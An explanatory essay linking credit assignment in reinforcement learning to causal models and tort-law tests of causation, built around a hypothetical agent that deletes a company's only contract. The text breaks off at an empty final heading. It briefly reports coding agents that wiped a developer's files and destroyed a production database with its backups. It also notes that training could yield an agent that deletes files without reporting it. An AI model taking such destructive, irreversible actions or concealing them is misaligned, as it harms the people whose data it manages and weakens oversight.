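# Attributing a harmful outcome to specific actions when training sequential decision makers

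## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions that preceded good scores more likely. The trainer is the person or team that sets the scores and adjusts the agent. Many agents act dozens or thousands of times before they receive any score. If the outcome is harmful, the trainer has to decide which of those actions to penalize, and that decision shapes what the agent learns.

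Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked for decades on how to divide credit for an outcome among the actions that came before it. Philosophers and computer scientists, mostly separately, have tried to define when one particular event causes another. Courts have had to settle the same sort of question case by case to decide whether someone must pay for damage.

### A file store and a lost contract

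Suppose a company has an agent manage its file store. The store holds a signed contract in two copies, one live and one in a backup set. One afternoon the agent does five things:

1. It renames a folder of photographs.
2. It purges an old backup set to free space. The only backup of the contract was in that set.
3. It compresses last year's log files.
4. It deletes a folder that it takes for a duplicate. The live copy of the contract was in that folder.
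5. It sends the manager a summary of the day's work.

The next morning somebody needs the contract, and it is permanently gone. For simplicity, we assume that none of these actions influenced the agent's choice of the later ones.

A trainer who penalizes only the last action penalizes the summary, which did no damage and may be how the company learns what happened. Enough of this training would produce an agent that deletes files and doesn't report it. Penalizing every action covers the purge and the deletion, but it penalizes the actions involving the photographs and the log files equally.

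That leaves the trainer who wants to penalize "the action that did it", which is ambiguous because two actions fit the description. The contract would have survived if the agent had skipped either the purge or the deletion, so both pass what lawyers call the but-for test. One could argue that the deletion caused the loss and the purge only made it possible, or equally that the purge was the reckless step and the deletion was the kind of slip that backups exist to repair.

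In September 2026, a developer reported a similar loss of real files in a Reddit post, since deleted, saying that the coding agent Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the story in *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook links to folders stored elsewhere for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The account comes from one developer. If it is right, the candidates for blame include the misreading of the links, the delete command and, as critics on Reddit insisted, the developer's lack of remote backups.

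A case from April 2026 is simpler in one respect, because the purge and the deletion were one action and nobody has to choose between them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent had destroyed the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. Crane did not put the whole blame on the agent. He also pointed to an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

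### Runs, returns and Minsky's problem

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters from the past. In the file store, it must at least record which copies of the contract exist: both at the start, only the live copy after the purge, and none after the deletion.

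The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run under a policy leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, with later rewards discounted:

Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 0 at every step, except for −1 at the last step if the contract no longer exists. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return from each of the five actions is −1. With γ = 0.9, the returns are −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1.00. The summary has the worst return because discounting ranks the actions by how close in time they are to the penalty. Neither set of returns singles out the purge or the deletion.

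Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the credit assignment problem in 1961. In a game such as chess, he wrote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues), and the learner has to distribute the credit among them. The same problem arises with failures. Minsky considered an even split, in which each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work where the decisions were sufficiently independent, but that such systems were correspondingly weak at solving problems. In the contract example, the decisions were not independent. Neither the purge nor the deletion would have done harm without the other, so neither has a separate share of the harm that an even split could approximate.

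Later authors have restated Minsky's problem many times, and their versions differ more than the survey suggests. Some ask how much past actions contributed to an observed outcome, while others ask how much an action influences future rewards. The survey treats these versions as agreeing on an informal notion, though it notes that the formal one remains unsettled. For the contract, the two questions can have quite different answers, and showing why requires a causal model.

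### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, that fix the variable's value from its direct causes. Variables that the model does not explain come from outside and act as background noise. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, introduces the idea with only two variables, a girl's throw of a stone and a window that breaks if she throws. The file store has an equally small version. Let D = 1 if the agent deletes the folder with the live copy, and L = 1 if the company loses the contract. Leave the purge out for the moment and treat the state of the backups as background: U = 1 if no usable backup exists, and U = 0 otherwise. Then

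L = D × U.

The equation has a direction, which ordinary algebra lacks. The deletion helps to determine the loss, and the loss does not determine the deletion.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving all the other equations unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). The other equations then determine the rest of the model. Setting D to 1 is written do(D = 1). If backups are unusable one time in a hundred, then P(L = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.01 and P(L = 1 | do(D = 0)) = 0, so deleting the folder carries a one per cent risk of losing the contract.

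A counterfactual is about what would have happened in this same run if the agent had acted differently. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it by a three-step procedure: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background variable U from what happened. The agent deleted the folder (D = 1) and the company lost the contract (L = 1), so U must have been 1. Action sets D to 0. Prediction solves the equations again with the same U and gives L = 0 × 1 = 0, so the company would still have the contract if the agent had left the folder alone. Within the model, this loss certainly depended on this deletion, even though the risk beforehand was one in a hundred.

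Counterfactuals require a more detailed model than interventions do. According to the textbook, two models can predict the same result for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Suppose the agent must store a file on disk A or disk B, and a power surge follows. In one model, the surge destroys both disks or neither, with equal probability. In the other, it destroys exactly one disk, and each is equally likely to be destroyed. Both models predict that the company loses the file half the time, whichever disk the agent chooses. A trainer who recorded only whether the file survived could not tell the models apart, even after repeating the choice a million times. But if the agent chooses A and loses the file, choosing B would have saved it in the second model and not in the first. Here someone could inspect disk B to find out, but often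 the result of the alternative action can't be observed.

The same framework can describe a whole trajectory. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats every state and action as a variable in a structural causal model, and a run as the one trajectory that the model generates from a given setting of its background variables. Changing an early action changes later states, and because the policy responds to states, the agent's later actions may change too. "If the agent had not purged the backups" therefore covers whatever the agent would have done next, which might include finding another way to free the space. The simplifying assumption about the five actions excluded this complication.

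### General and actual causation

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, distinguishes general causation, which concerns tendencies, from actual causation, which concerns a specific event. "Does smoking cause cancer?" is a question about general causation, while "Did Bob's smoking cause his lung cancer?" is about actual causation. Deleting the folder generally carries only a one per cent risk of harm, but on this occasion the loss depended entirely on the deletion.

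An action that tends to cause harm may also play no part in a particular harm. For example, the agent might have given every employee permission to delete contracts earlier that day. This is dangerous, and over many runs it would cause the company to lose files. But if nobody used the permission that afternoon, it played no part in losing this contract. The web essay *Type and Token Causality* has an example closer to robotics, in which an agent pushes a block through a space with obstacles. Every obstacle can affect the block, so each has a general causal relation to where the block ends up. In a given run, only the obstacles that come close enough to the block affect it.

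According to *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024), many reinforcement learning methods encode how actions affect states in general, without considering how a specific action affected a specific state.

Modeling a single case is not enough to get from general to actual causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In its example, two children, Billy and Suzy, have stones, and a window breaks if either of them throws. Suzy throws and Billy does not. The model covers one window at one moment, and it correctly includes an arrow from Billy's behavior to the window, since Billy could have broken it. But Billy's behavior did not cause the window to break. Identifying the actual cause requires a further criterion that uses both the model's equations and what actually happened.

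The distinction between general and particular questions also differs from the distinction between questions asked before and after the event. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) criticizes the usual terminology for conflating the two, and cites personalized medicine as a field that makes forecasts about individuals. Similarly, an agent might predict whether deleting this folder now, with these backups, would lose this contract, which is a question about a particular case before the event.

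The further condition has no agreed definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) says that every existing framework has a precise account of general causation, but that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been hard to find. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several.

### Improving the agent and judging what it did

People attribute outcomes for at least two purposes, which require different facts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes someone who, after another house has burned, wants to know what could set fire to his own. General causal relationships are enough for this forward-looking question if the two houses are alike in the relevant ways. Deciding who was responsible for the fire that did happen is a backward-looking question. In software engineering, *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*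 (2021) associates forward notions of responsibility with system design and backward notions with inspection after a failure. According to *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026), the question in debugging is what caused a certain test to fail.

A trainer falls between the two, because the aim is better behavior in future runs but the evidence is a run that is over. One view is that the trainer can ignore actual causation. If deleting apparent duplicates is worth the one per cent risk, a penalty for the one deletion that went wrong teaches the agent to avoid a sensible action because of bad luck. On this view, the trainer needs the expected effect of each action, averaged over many runs.

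Pignatelli and colleagues give an example of how little a trainer with this aim may need to know. An agent makes a series of choices, and the first alone determines whether it ends with a reward of 1 or 0. Any policy that gets the first choice right is optimal, whatever it does afterwards. The later actions in a successful run are therefore optimal too, even though they contributed nothing to the success. An optimal policy is enough for someone who cares only about performance, but it doesn't identify which action produced the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that finding an optimal policy does not amount to solving the credit assignment problem.

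Estimating average risks accurately takes many runs, and a company will not agree to lose a few hundred contracts so that its agent can learn a one per cent risk. When harm is rare and serious, it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each recorded case, and that means asking what caused the harm. A trainer who knows that the deletion caused the loss must still decide whether to discourage deletions, purges, or only deletions made without checking for backups. A court deciding whether the company's supplier owes damages, by contrast, needs to know what caused this particular loss, which it cannot learn from a low general risk.

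### Three variants that make trouble

In the basic example each of the two harmful actions was necessary for the loss. Small changes to the story remove that convenience.

Overdetermination occurs when two or more causes operate together and each is sufficient for the outcome. For example, in a single batch, the agent wipes the only copy of an encrypted contract and destroys its only decryption key. Preemption occurs when one cause produces the outcome and cuts off another that would have produced it. For example, the agent deletes the only copy in the afternoon, before the cleanup job it had scheduled for midnight can do so. An omission is a failure to do something that would have prevented the outcome. For example, the agent receives a warning that the disk with the only copy is failing but does not copy the contract elsewhere, and the disk fails.

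Without the wiping, the company still could not read its contract, and without the afternoon deletion, the contract would still disappear at midnight. The failing disk is difficult for a different reason. The agent never made a copy, so the trajectory has no entry for one, only entries for what the agent did instead at every step between the warning and the failure.

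## How courts decide whether an act was a cause in fact

Judges have decided disputes that resemble all three variants. They have to reach an answer, since either the defendant pays or the victim bears the loss, and lawyers on each side attack whatever test the judge applies. A test that remains in use after decades of these attacks is at least workable. It may differ from the test used in another state or in a criminal trial, because each court applies its own jurisdiction's law for its own purpose.

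Most of the cases below come from tort law, which makes people compensate others for wrongful harm, and most concern negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the harm. The court then asks separately whether the law should hold the defendant responsible, which may depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, attribute much of the confusion about causation to lawyers' habit of using causal language for both questions.

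### The but-for test

On 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen in London drank tea at about five in the morning and began vomiting. At about eight they went to a hospital emergency department. The doctor on duty did not see them, and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. Arsenic in the tea killed one of them, Mr. Barnett, about five hours later, and his widow sued. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, the judge found that the hospital had breached its standard of care. Mrs. Barnett still lost, because even if the hospital had admitted her husband, he would have had little or no chance of receiving the antidote in time.

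The judge was applying the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The hospital's negligence was an omission, so he had to imagine the treatment it should have given. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, defines the negligent aspect of conduct as the minimum change that would have made it non-negligent. For the hospital, that change is competent treatment from eight o'clock, with the same arsenic already in the patient.

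A trainer has no such rule for choosing the alternative. "If the agent had not deleted the folder" could mean that it did nothing, that it checked for backups, or that it asked the manager, who might have approved the deletion. Whether the contract would still have been lost depends on which alternative the trainer chooses.

The plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the harm (Weigand, 2019, *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*). The plaintiff does not have to be certain about what would have happened without that conduct.

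### Merged fires and the "substantial factor"

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a landowner claimed that a spark from a train had started a fire in a bog, which later flared up and destroyed his property. The railway replied that other fires had done the damage or had absorbed its fire on the way. Suppose two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed the property. The railway and whoever started the other fire can each truthfully say that the property would have burned without their fire, so under the but-for test neither fire was a cause. The example of the wiped contract and its destroyed key has the same structure.

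The trial judge told the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage, and the Minnesota Supreme Court approved. Twenty-two years earlier, in *Cook*, a case against the same railway, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed recovery only if someone was also responsible for the other fire, as Carpenter (1935) explains in *Concurrent Causation*. The Wisconsin court partly retreated in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), saying that such a rule would make a wrongdoer "a favorite of the law". It placed the burden on the railway to show that its fire was not responsible for the damage. But Carpenter reads the court as still assuming that the railway would escape liability if the other fire had a natural origin.

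Later scholars disagree about which rule courts now follow. Fischer (1992) reports in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* that most modern courts hold the wrongdoer liable whatever the source of the other fire. Wright reports that courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that innocent events would have done the same harm anyway. He regards this as a limit on liability and still counts the excused defendant's fire as a cause. A trainer who relies only on the verdicts in such cases could therefore mistake a decision about liability for a decision about causation.

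"Substantial factor" originally had a different purpose. Weigand traces the phrase to a 1911 article by Jeremiah Smith, who did not object to the but-for test but wanted a practical limit on liability for remote consequences. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, adopted the phrase in its first Restatement of Torts in 1934 and kept it in the second in 1965. Courts then used it both to include merged fires, which fail the but-for test, and to exclude but-for causes that seemed trivial. Dan Dobbs, a torts scholar whom Weigand quotes, called it "not so much a test as an incantation", and juries received little guidance on what it meant.

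The Restatements' rule for merged fires was that an act could be a substantial factor without being necessary if two "actively operating" forces were each sufficient for the harm. Wright uses the example of a chain that can carry 200 pounds to show that the word "actively" is a poor fit. Bob lets one link rust, which reduces the chain's capacity to 150 pounds. Carol, unaware of the rust, loads it with 220 pounds, and it breaks at the rusty link. The rust and the excess load were each enough to break the chain. But rust on a link is not an active force, so under the rule, neither counts as having contributed.

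Some causes are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners each discharged a small amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single discharge would have done this, and presumably no single mill could have prevented it by stopping. The court held that all the defendants had caused the injury. In a simpler example from Carpenter, three people push a car over a precipice when any two would have been strong enough. He concludes that passing the but-for test proves that an act was a cause, but an act that fails the test may still have been one.

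### The NESS test

The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a broader test in 1959, and Wright developed it under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In Wright's 2001 version, a condition contributed to an outcome exactly when it belonged to some set of earlier, actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. In practice, this takes four steps:

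1. State what an outcome of this kind requires. For a fire to destroy a house, there must be a large enough fire, fuel along its path, oxygen, no downpour, and a house still standing when the fire arrives.
2. From the conditions that actually existed, assemble a set that includes the candidate cause and leaves out its competitor.
3. Check that the set meets every requirement in step 1.
4. Remove the candidate. If the rest of the set is no longer sufficient, the candidate was a cause.

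When two fires merge and burn down a house, the railway's fire, the fuel, the oxygen and the standing house form a sufficient set. Without the railway's fire, the rest of the set is not enough to burn the house down. The same is true of the other fire, so both are causes. Step 4 excludes irrelevant facts, such as a pink ribbon worn by the person who lit a fire. A set that includes the ribbon would still be sufficient without it.

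Now suppose the other fire burns the house down before the railway's fire gets there. The railway's fire fails at step 3 because no house was standing when it arrived. It would have been sufficient without the other fire, but it was not in fact sufficient. The other fire meets every requirement, so it is the only one of the two that is a cause.

In the case of the polluted creek, suppose that any fifteen of the twenty-six discharges would have ruined the land. A set of fifteen is then sufficient, but it would not be if any one discharge were removed. Each mill's discharge belongs to such a set, so every mill is a cause. Wright extends the method to a small fire that joins a fire large enough to destroy the house alone. He describes the large fire only as "at least" big enough to do the damage together with the small one. That description is true, and it makes the small fire necessary to the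 set. Mark Kelman, whom Fischer cites, called the extension "hopelessly vague". It also appears to make a match thrown into a forest fire a cause of the damage, so the law would need some other rule to avoid holding the person who threw it liable.

Jane Stapleton, another torts scholar, proposed a seemingly easier method, in which an act played a role if removing other factors one at a time, in some order, makes the outcome depend on it. This gives the right result for two hunters who shoot a person simultaneously, but Wright objects that it fails in cases of preemption. For example, Bob poisons Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. If we remove the shot, Mary's death depends on the poison, so Stapleton's method makes Bob a cause of her death even though the shot killed her.

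### Objections to NESS

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, accept that NESS handles merged fires better than the but-for test does, but they doubt that it can define causation. In one of their examples, someone plants a bomb in a house, set to explode when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years but happens to decay after five minutes. Planting the bomb was plainly a cause of the explosion, yet no set of conditions at the time made an explosion certain, or even likely. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but both tests fail if someone else also plants an ordinary bomb that would have destroyed the house ten minutes later. A defender of NESS could add the decay itself to the set of conditions, since it came before the explosion and guaranteed it. That reply is not available where chance enters at the last step, as it may when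 exposure to a chemical raises the odds of cancer.

Their example of two bridges is harder to answer. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and keeps a ship from reaching port, and a second collapsed bridge blocks the river farther upstream. Wright had said that the farther bridge did not cause the delay because the ship never reached it. But by the laws of nature, the farther blockage, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route together guarantee that the ship will not get to port. The other two conditions do not guarantee this without the farther blockage, so the farther bridge passes the test.

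Wright replied that sufficiency has to be causal, meaning that every condition of the relevant causal generalization was met on the occasion. A blocked channel delays a ship by stopping it, so the ship has to get there. This excludes the farther bridge, but Fumerton and Kress had already objected that if "sufficient" means "causally sufficient", the definition of a cause relies on the notion of causation. Wright and Puppe later drew on John Stuart Mill's account of causal laws as unconditional regularities, learned from observation, that belong to the simplest set able to explain events. They argue that these conditions avoid the usual counterexamples to defining causation by regularity. The conditions may not exclude the farther bridge, though, since "no ship passes a blocked channel" looks like a fairly unconditional regularity. Someone who already knows which process ran to completion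 can still use NESS to check whether an act belonged to it.

Weigand, a practicing lawyer, is more concerned with the test's effect on defendants. Under the test, a person can be liable as a member of a set even if their conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. Weigand thinks this weakens the link between a wrong and a loss that justifies making an individual pay. Weigand would instead have courts decide difficult cases under existing rules on people who act together, and would strictly limit any looser standard.

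Wright's creek example had effectively answered this in 2001. If the law required each mill's discharge to be necessary or sufficient, no mill would count as having contributed to the stench, even though it came entirely from the mills' sewage. A rule about planned joint action would not cover the mills, because they had no common plan. Weigand's strongest point concerns cases where nobody knows how much each defendant contributed. A loose instruction may then let a jury find causation without evidence, but that is a problem of proof and would arise under any definition.

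Wright agrees that jurors cannot be expected to apply NESS in its technical form. He proposes that they start with the but-for test. If the act fails that test, jurors ask whether it was sufficient independently of competing causes and whether anything preempted it. If it fails this test too, they ask whether it was even a small part of a completed account of how the injury came about.

### Omissions and the duty to act

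Omissions are far more numerous than acts. In an example from Fumerton and Kress, a switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. The collision also would not have happened if your brother had been watching the switchman closely, or if Bill Gates had. Each of these omissions passes the but-for test and belongs to a sufficient set.

Courts limit whose failures to act they examine by asking who had a duty to act. The switchman had such a duty and Gates did not, so nobody needs to examine what Gates failed to do. Duties to protect people from others' carelessness are fairly rare. Wright notes that US courts recognize them only within certain relationships. Whether someone had a duty is a judgment about what they ought to have done, and no test of causation can settle it. Likewise, before anyone can say that the agent warned about a failing disk caused the loss by not copying the contract,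 someone has to decide that copying it was the agent's job.

Even when the duty is clear, it can be hard to prove that an omission caused harm. Fischer illustrates this with a steam locomotive that ran without a spark arrester, a device that catches sparks. The plaintiff must show that a spark from the engine landed on a plant, that it started the fire, and that an arrester would have stopped it. The last point is easy to show if arresters stop 99.9 per cent of sparks, and much harder if they stop 70 per cent. If the negligence was a manufacturer's failure to tell the railway to fit an arrester, the plaintiff must also show that the railway would have read the warning and obeyed it. Wright objects that this comparison between omissions and acts is unfair, because damaging an existing arrester is an act and raises the same question about whether an intact one would have stopped the spark.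 On that view, the extra difficulty comes from reasoning about safeguards, whether someone omitted them or broke them.

Courts often make causation easier for the plaintiff to prove when the missing precaution was meant to prevent exactly the kind of accident that occurred. Some let the jury decide on weak evidence, and others presume that the precaution would have worked unless the defendant shows otherwise.

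The most disputed cases involve two omissions, each sufficient for the harm. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company negligently rented out a car with bad brakes, the driver negligently failed to apply them, and the car hit a pedestrian. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the company's negligence had not caused the accident. Under the but-for test, the driver's negligence was not a cause either, because braking would have been useless with those brakes, even though the pedestrian would have been unhurt if both had done their duty.

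In 1985 Wright argued that only the driver's omission was a cause, not the rental company's. Failing to press the pedal prevents braking whether or not the brakes work, while bad brakes matter only if somebody presses the pedal, and nobody did. Fischer replied that the same reasoning could make the rental company's omission the only cause. Failing to repair the brakes prevents braking whether or not anybody presses the pedal, while failing to press it matters only if the brakes work, and they did not. Because NESS seemed to support both conclusions equally well, Fischer inferred that judges must be choosing between them on policy grounds or from an intuition that the test does not capture.

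Wright conceded in 2001 that his argument had been too brief and could seemingly be reversed. His fuller version depends on the order in which a safeguard operates. The condition of the brakes matters only after somebody presses the pedal, so if nobody presses it, the driver's omission preempts the company's. Wright contrasts this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions are causes.

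This gives a reason for the verdict in *Saunders* that does not depend on which party was negligent last. The date of an omission is a poor guide because a safeguard installed years ago may operate only after a decision made today. But the bare definition of NESS does not include the order of operation. Wright considers it part of the concept of causal sufficiency, so the person applying the test must again already understand the mechanism.

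Wright's account also does not fit every decision. Fischer collected cases in which a manufacturer left a warning off a product and the user never read the label. Many courts excuse the manufacturer, as Wright's account would. A few require only that the sale of the defective product caused the harm, whether or not a warning would have helped. Others presume that the user would have read a proper warning, and they differ on what evidence defeats the presumption. Oklahoma's highest court asked whether a reasonable person would have heeded the warning, which can make the manufacturer liable to someone who certainly would not have heeded it. These rules may sensibly encourage manufacturers to print warnings, but they cannot all be answers to the same factual question.

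### Where the law now stands

The third Restatement, published in 2010, dropped "substantial factor" from its test. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule. If each of several acts would, without the others, have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time, Section 27 treats each as a factual cause. This covers two fires that merge and burn down a house, but not a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, because on its own it would have burned the house later. An official comment also includes acts that are too small to be sufficient alone but are necessary to a sufficient set, which Weigand identifies as the NESS test. In *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), a federal appeals court stressed that "sufficient" means the act would in fact have produced the harm, so showing that a substance can cause cancer is not enough.

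A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts made aware of it increasingly do too, though Wright is its leading advocate. Massachusetts moved toward the but-for test in 2021, in *Doull v. Foster*. A jury had found that a nurse practitioner was negligent in treating a patient who later died, but that the negligence had not caused the harm. The plaintiffs argued that the trial judge should have asked the jury whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's highest court upheld the but-for instruction and abandoned the substantial-factor test in most negligence cases, even those with several possible causes. It provided for a separate instruction where several causes are each sufficient to produce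 the harm.

The court did not decide how to treat toxic exposure cases. In asbestos cases, Weigand explains, doctors cannot determine what dose of fibers is needed to cause the disease, and a worker may have inhaled fibers from many companies' products over decades. Massachusetts had therefore allowed plaintiffs to prove causation by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to the disease. Under a strict but-for test, each company could have argued that the other companies' products would have caused the disease anyway.

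In 2014 the US Supreme Court decided twice whether contributing to a harm was enough to count as causing it, and its answer depended on what was at stake. In *Burrage v. United States*, a man had died after a long drug binge that included heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the drug sold. Medical experts said that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that this was not enough and that the prosecution had to prove but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have been sufficient to kill on its own.

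*Paroline v. United States* concerned compensation for a woman whose uncle had abused her as a child and circulated images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline had possessed two of the images, and thousands of other people had possessed images of her. She sought nearly $3.4 million. Her losses would have been much the same without Paroline, so a strict but-for test would have excused him and, by the same argument, almost every other possessor. The Court held that he owed her some compensation, but not for the whole loss. It told trial judges to order an amount that fits each defendant's relative role in the causal process behind her losses, and gave them rough guideposts rather than a formula. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant.

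## How courts limit responsibility for remote consequences

Every harm has far more factual causes than a court could sensibly hold people responsible for. *Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, a legal text, gives the example that mankind might still be in Eden if Adam had not bitten an apple, which would make his bite a but-for cause of every murder today. Similarly, the contract in the file store would have survived if the company had never bought an agent. Courts use a further requirement, proximate cause, to narrow the candidate causes identified by the but-for test and NESS.

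CALI's casebook *Negligence* calls cause in fact a descriptive question and proximate cause a normative one. Lawyers have long disputed whether proximate cause is normative. According to *Proximate Cause Explained*, formalists hold that it is just the ordinary notion of a cause, which anyone can establish by investigating the facts, while legal realists see it as a disguised judgment about responsibility. Judge Andrews of New York took the realist side in 1928, when he wrote that courts decide where to stop tracing consequences by "practical politics" rather than logic.

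### Directness and foreseeability

In 1921 the English Court of Appeal limited responsibility for negligence to its direct consequences. Stevedores were moving cases of benzine between the holds of a ship when the sling or its rope knocked a board into the hold. The board struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although a falling board might well do some damage. The charterers, who were responsible for the stevedores, still had to pay almost £200,000. Bankes (1921), in *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co*, reasoned that if a negligent act directly causes damage, what the defendant could have anticipated is irrelevant. Another judge in the case, Scrutton, excluded damage due to "independent causes having no connection with the negligent act".

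Forty years later the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, rejected this rule. The charterers of the ship *Wagon Mound* had carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. At a wharf about 600 feet away, the works manager stopped all welding, made inquiries, and resumed it after concluding that it was safe. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto some cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the charterers had no reason to know that furnace oil could burn on water.

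The Australian courts had followed *Polemis* and held the charterers liable. Simonds (1961), in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, reversed the decision on negligence and made liability depend on whether a reasonable person should have foreseen damage of that kind. The oil had also foreseeably fouled the wharf's slipways, but Simonds did not think this could make the charterers liable for the fire. Under *Polemis*, if two neighbors suffered the same unforeseeable fire damage, one might be compensated for it only because he also had some oil on a slipway. Simonds also objected to judging people with hindsight, writing that "After the event even a fool is wise." The new test could extend liability as well as restrict it, since a defendant who should have foreseen the intervening events is liable for indirect damage too.

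Whether a court finds damage too remote depends on how broadly it describes the kind of damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and an explosion burned him. The lower court had dismissed his claim because it considered this type of accident unforeseeable. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not.

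Scholars now face the same choice over AI. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), some argue that courts should ask whether alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even when nobody could have predicted the specific failure. The paper accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

### Who was in danger

Foreseeability can also apply to the victim. In *Palsgraf*, a New York case, a railroad guard pushed a passenger from behind to help him onto a moving train. The passenger dropped a package wrapped in newspaper, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales farther down the platform, injuring Mrs. Palsgraf.

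She lost by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guard may have wronged the man with the package but had not been negligent toward her, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. The court therefore did not decide the question of proximate cause.

Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that proximate cause should set the limit. He discussed a chauffeur who negligently hits a car without knowing it is full of dynamite. The explosion kills a pedestrian nearby, injures someone at a window a block away, and startles a nursemaid ten blocks away into dropping a baby. Andrews would have let the judge or jury ask what one might ordinarily expect to follow an explosion. By that standard, Mrs. Palsgraf's injury was quite predictable because she was only about twenty-five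 or thirty feet away.

Much of the disagreement is about when to make the forecast. Cardozo made it from the moment of the push, and Andrews largely from the moment of the explosion. A trainer who estimates the expected return must also choose a starting point, and the choice matters because an outcome that is very unlikely from one state can be almost certain from the next. If the trainer starts from a state where the agent's mistake has already begun to do damage, most of the remaining harm will look foreseeable.

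### The risk that made the act careless

Section 29 of the third Restatement limits liability to physical harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) describes how a court applies this limit. The court first lists the harms that could have led a jury to call the conduct careless, then checks whether the plaintiff's harm is among them.

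In the standard example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, but an unloaded gun would have broken the toe too, so the hunter is not liable. Zipursky points out that a child dropping a gun is foreseeable. A simple foreseeability test would therefore hold the hunter liable.

In an example from H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a boulder falls on a speeding car and injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed the car at any other speed, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But the risk of falling boulders is not what makes speeding careless, and a slower car might have arrived just in time to be hit by one. In *Paroline*, excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court said that proximate cause excludes such coincidences, where the result is better described as "mere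 fortuity".

Hurd and Moore, in *Negligence in the Air*, try to refute the standard entirely. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, argues that it does not match what courts do, although the Restatements' drafters have long tried to establish it. He proposes that a defendant is responsible for harm that occurs while a foreseeable risk is playing out, before the resulting hazards have dissipated. This seems to cover some odd injuries at the scene of an ordinary car crash, even if nobody would give them as reasons to drive carefully.

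### When a later act breaks the chain

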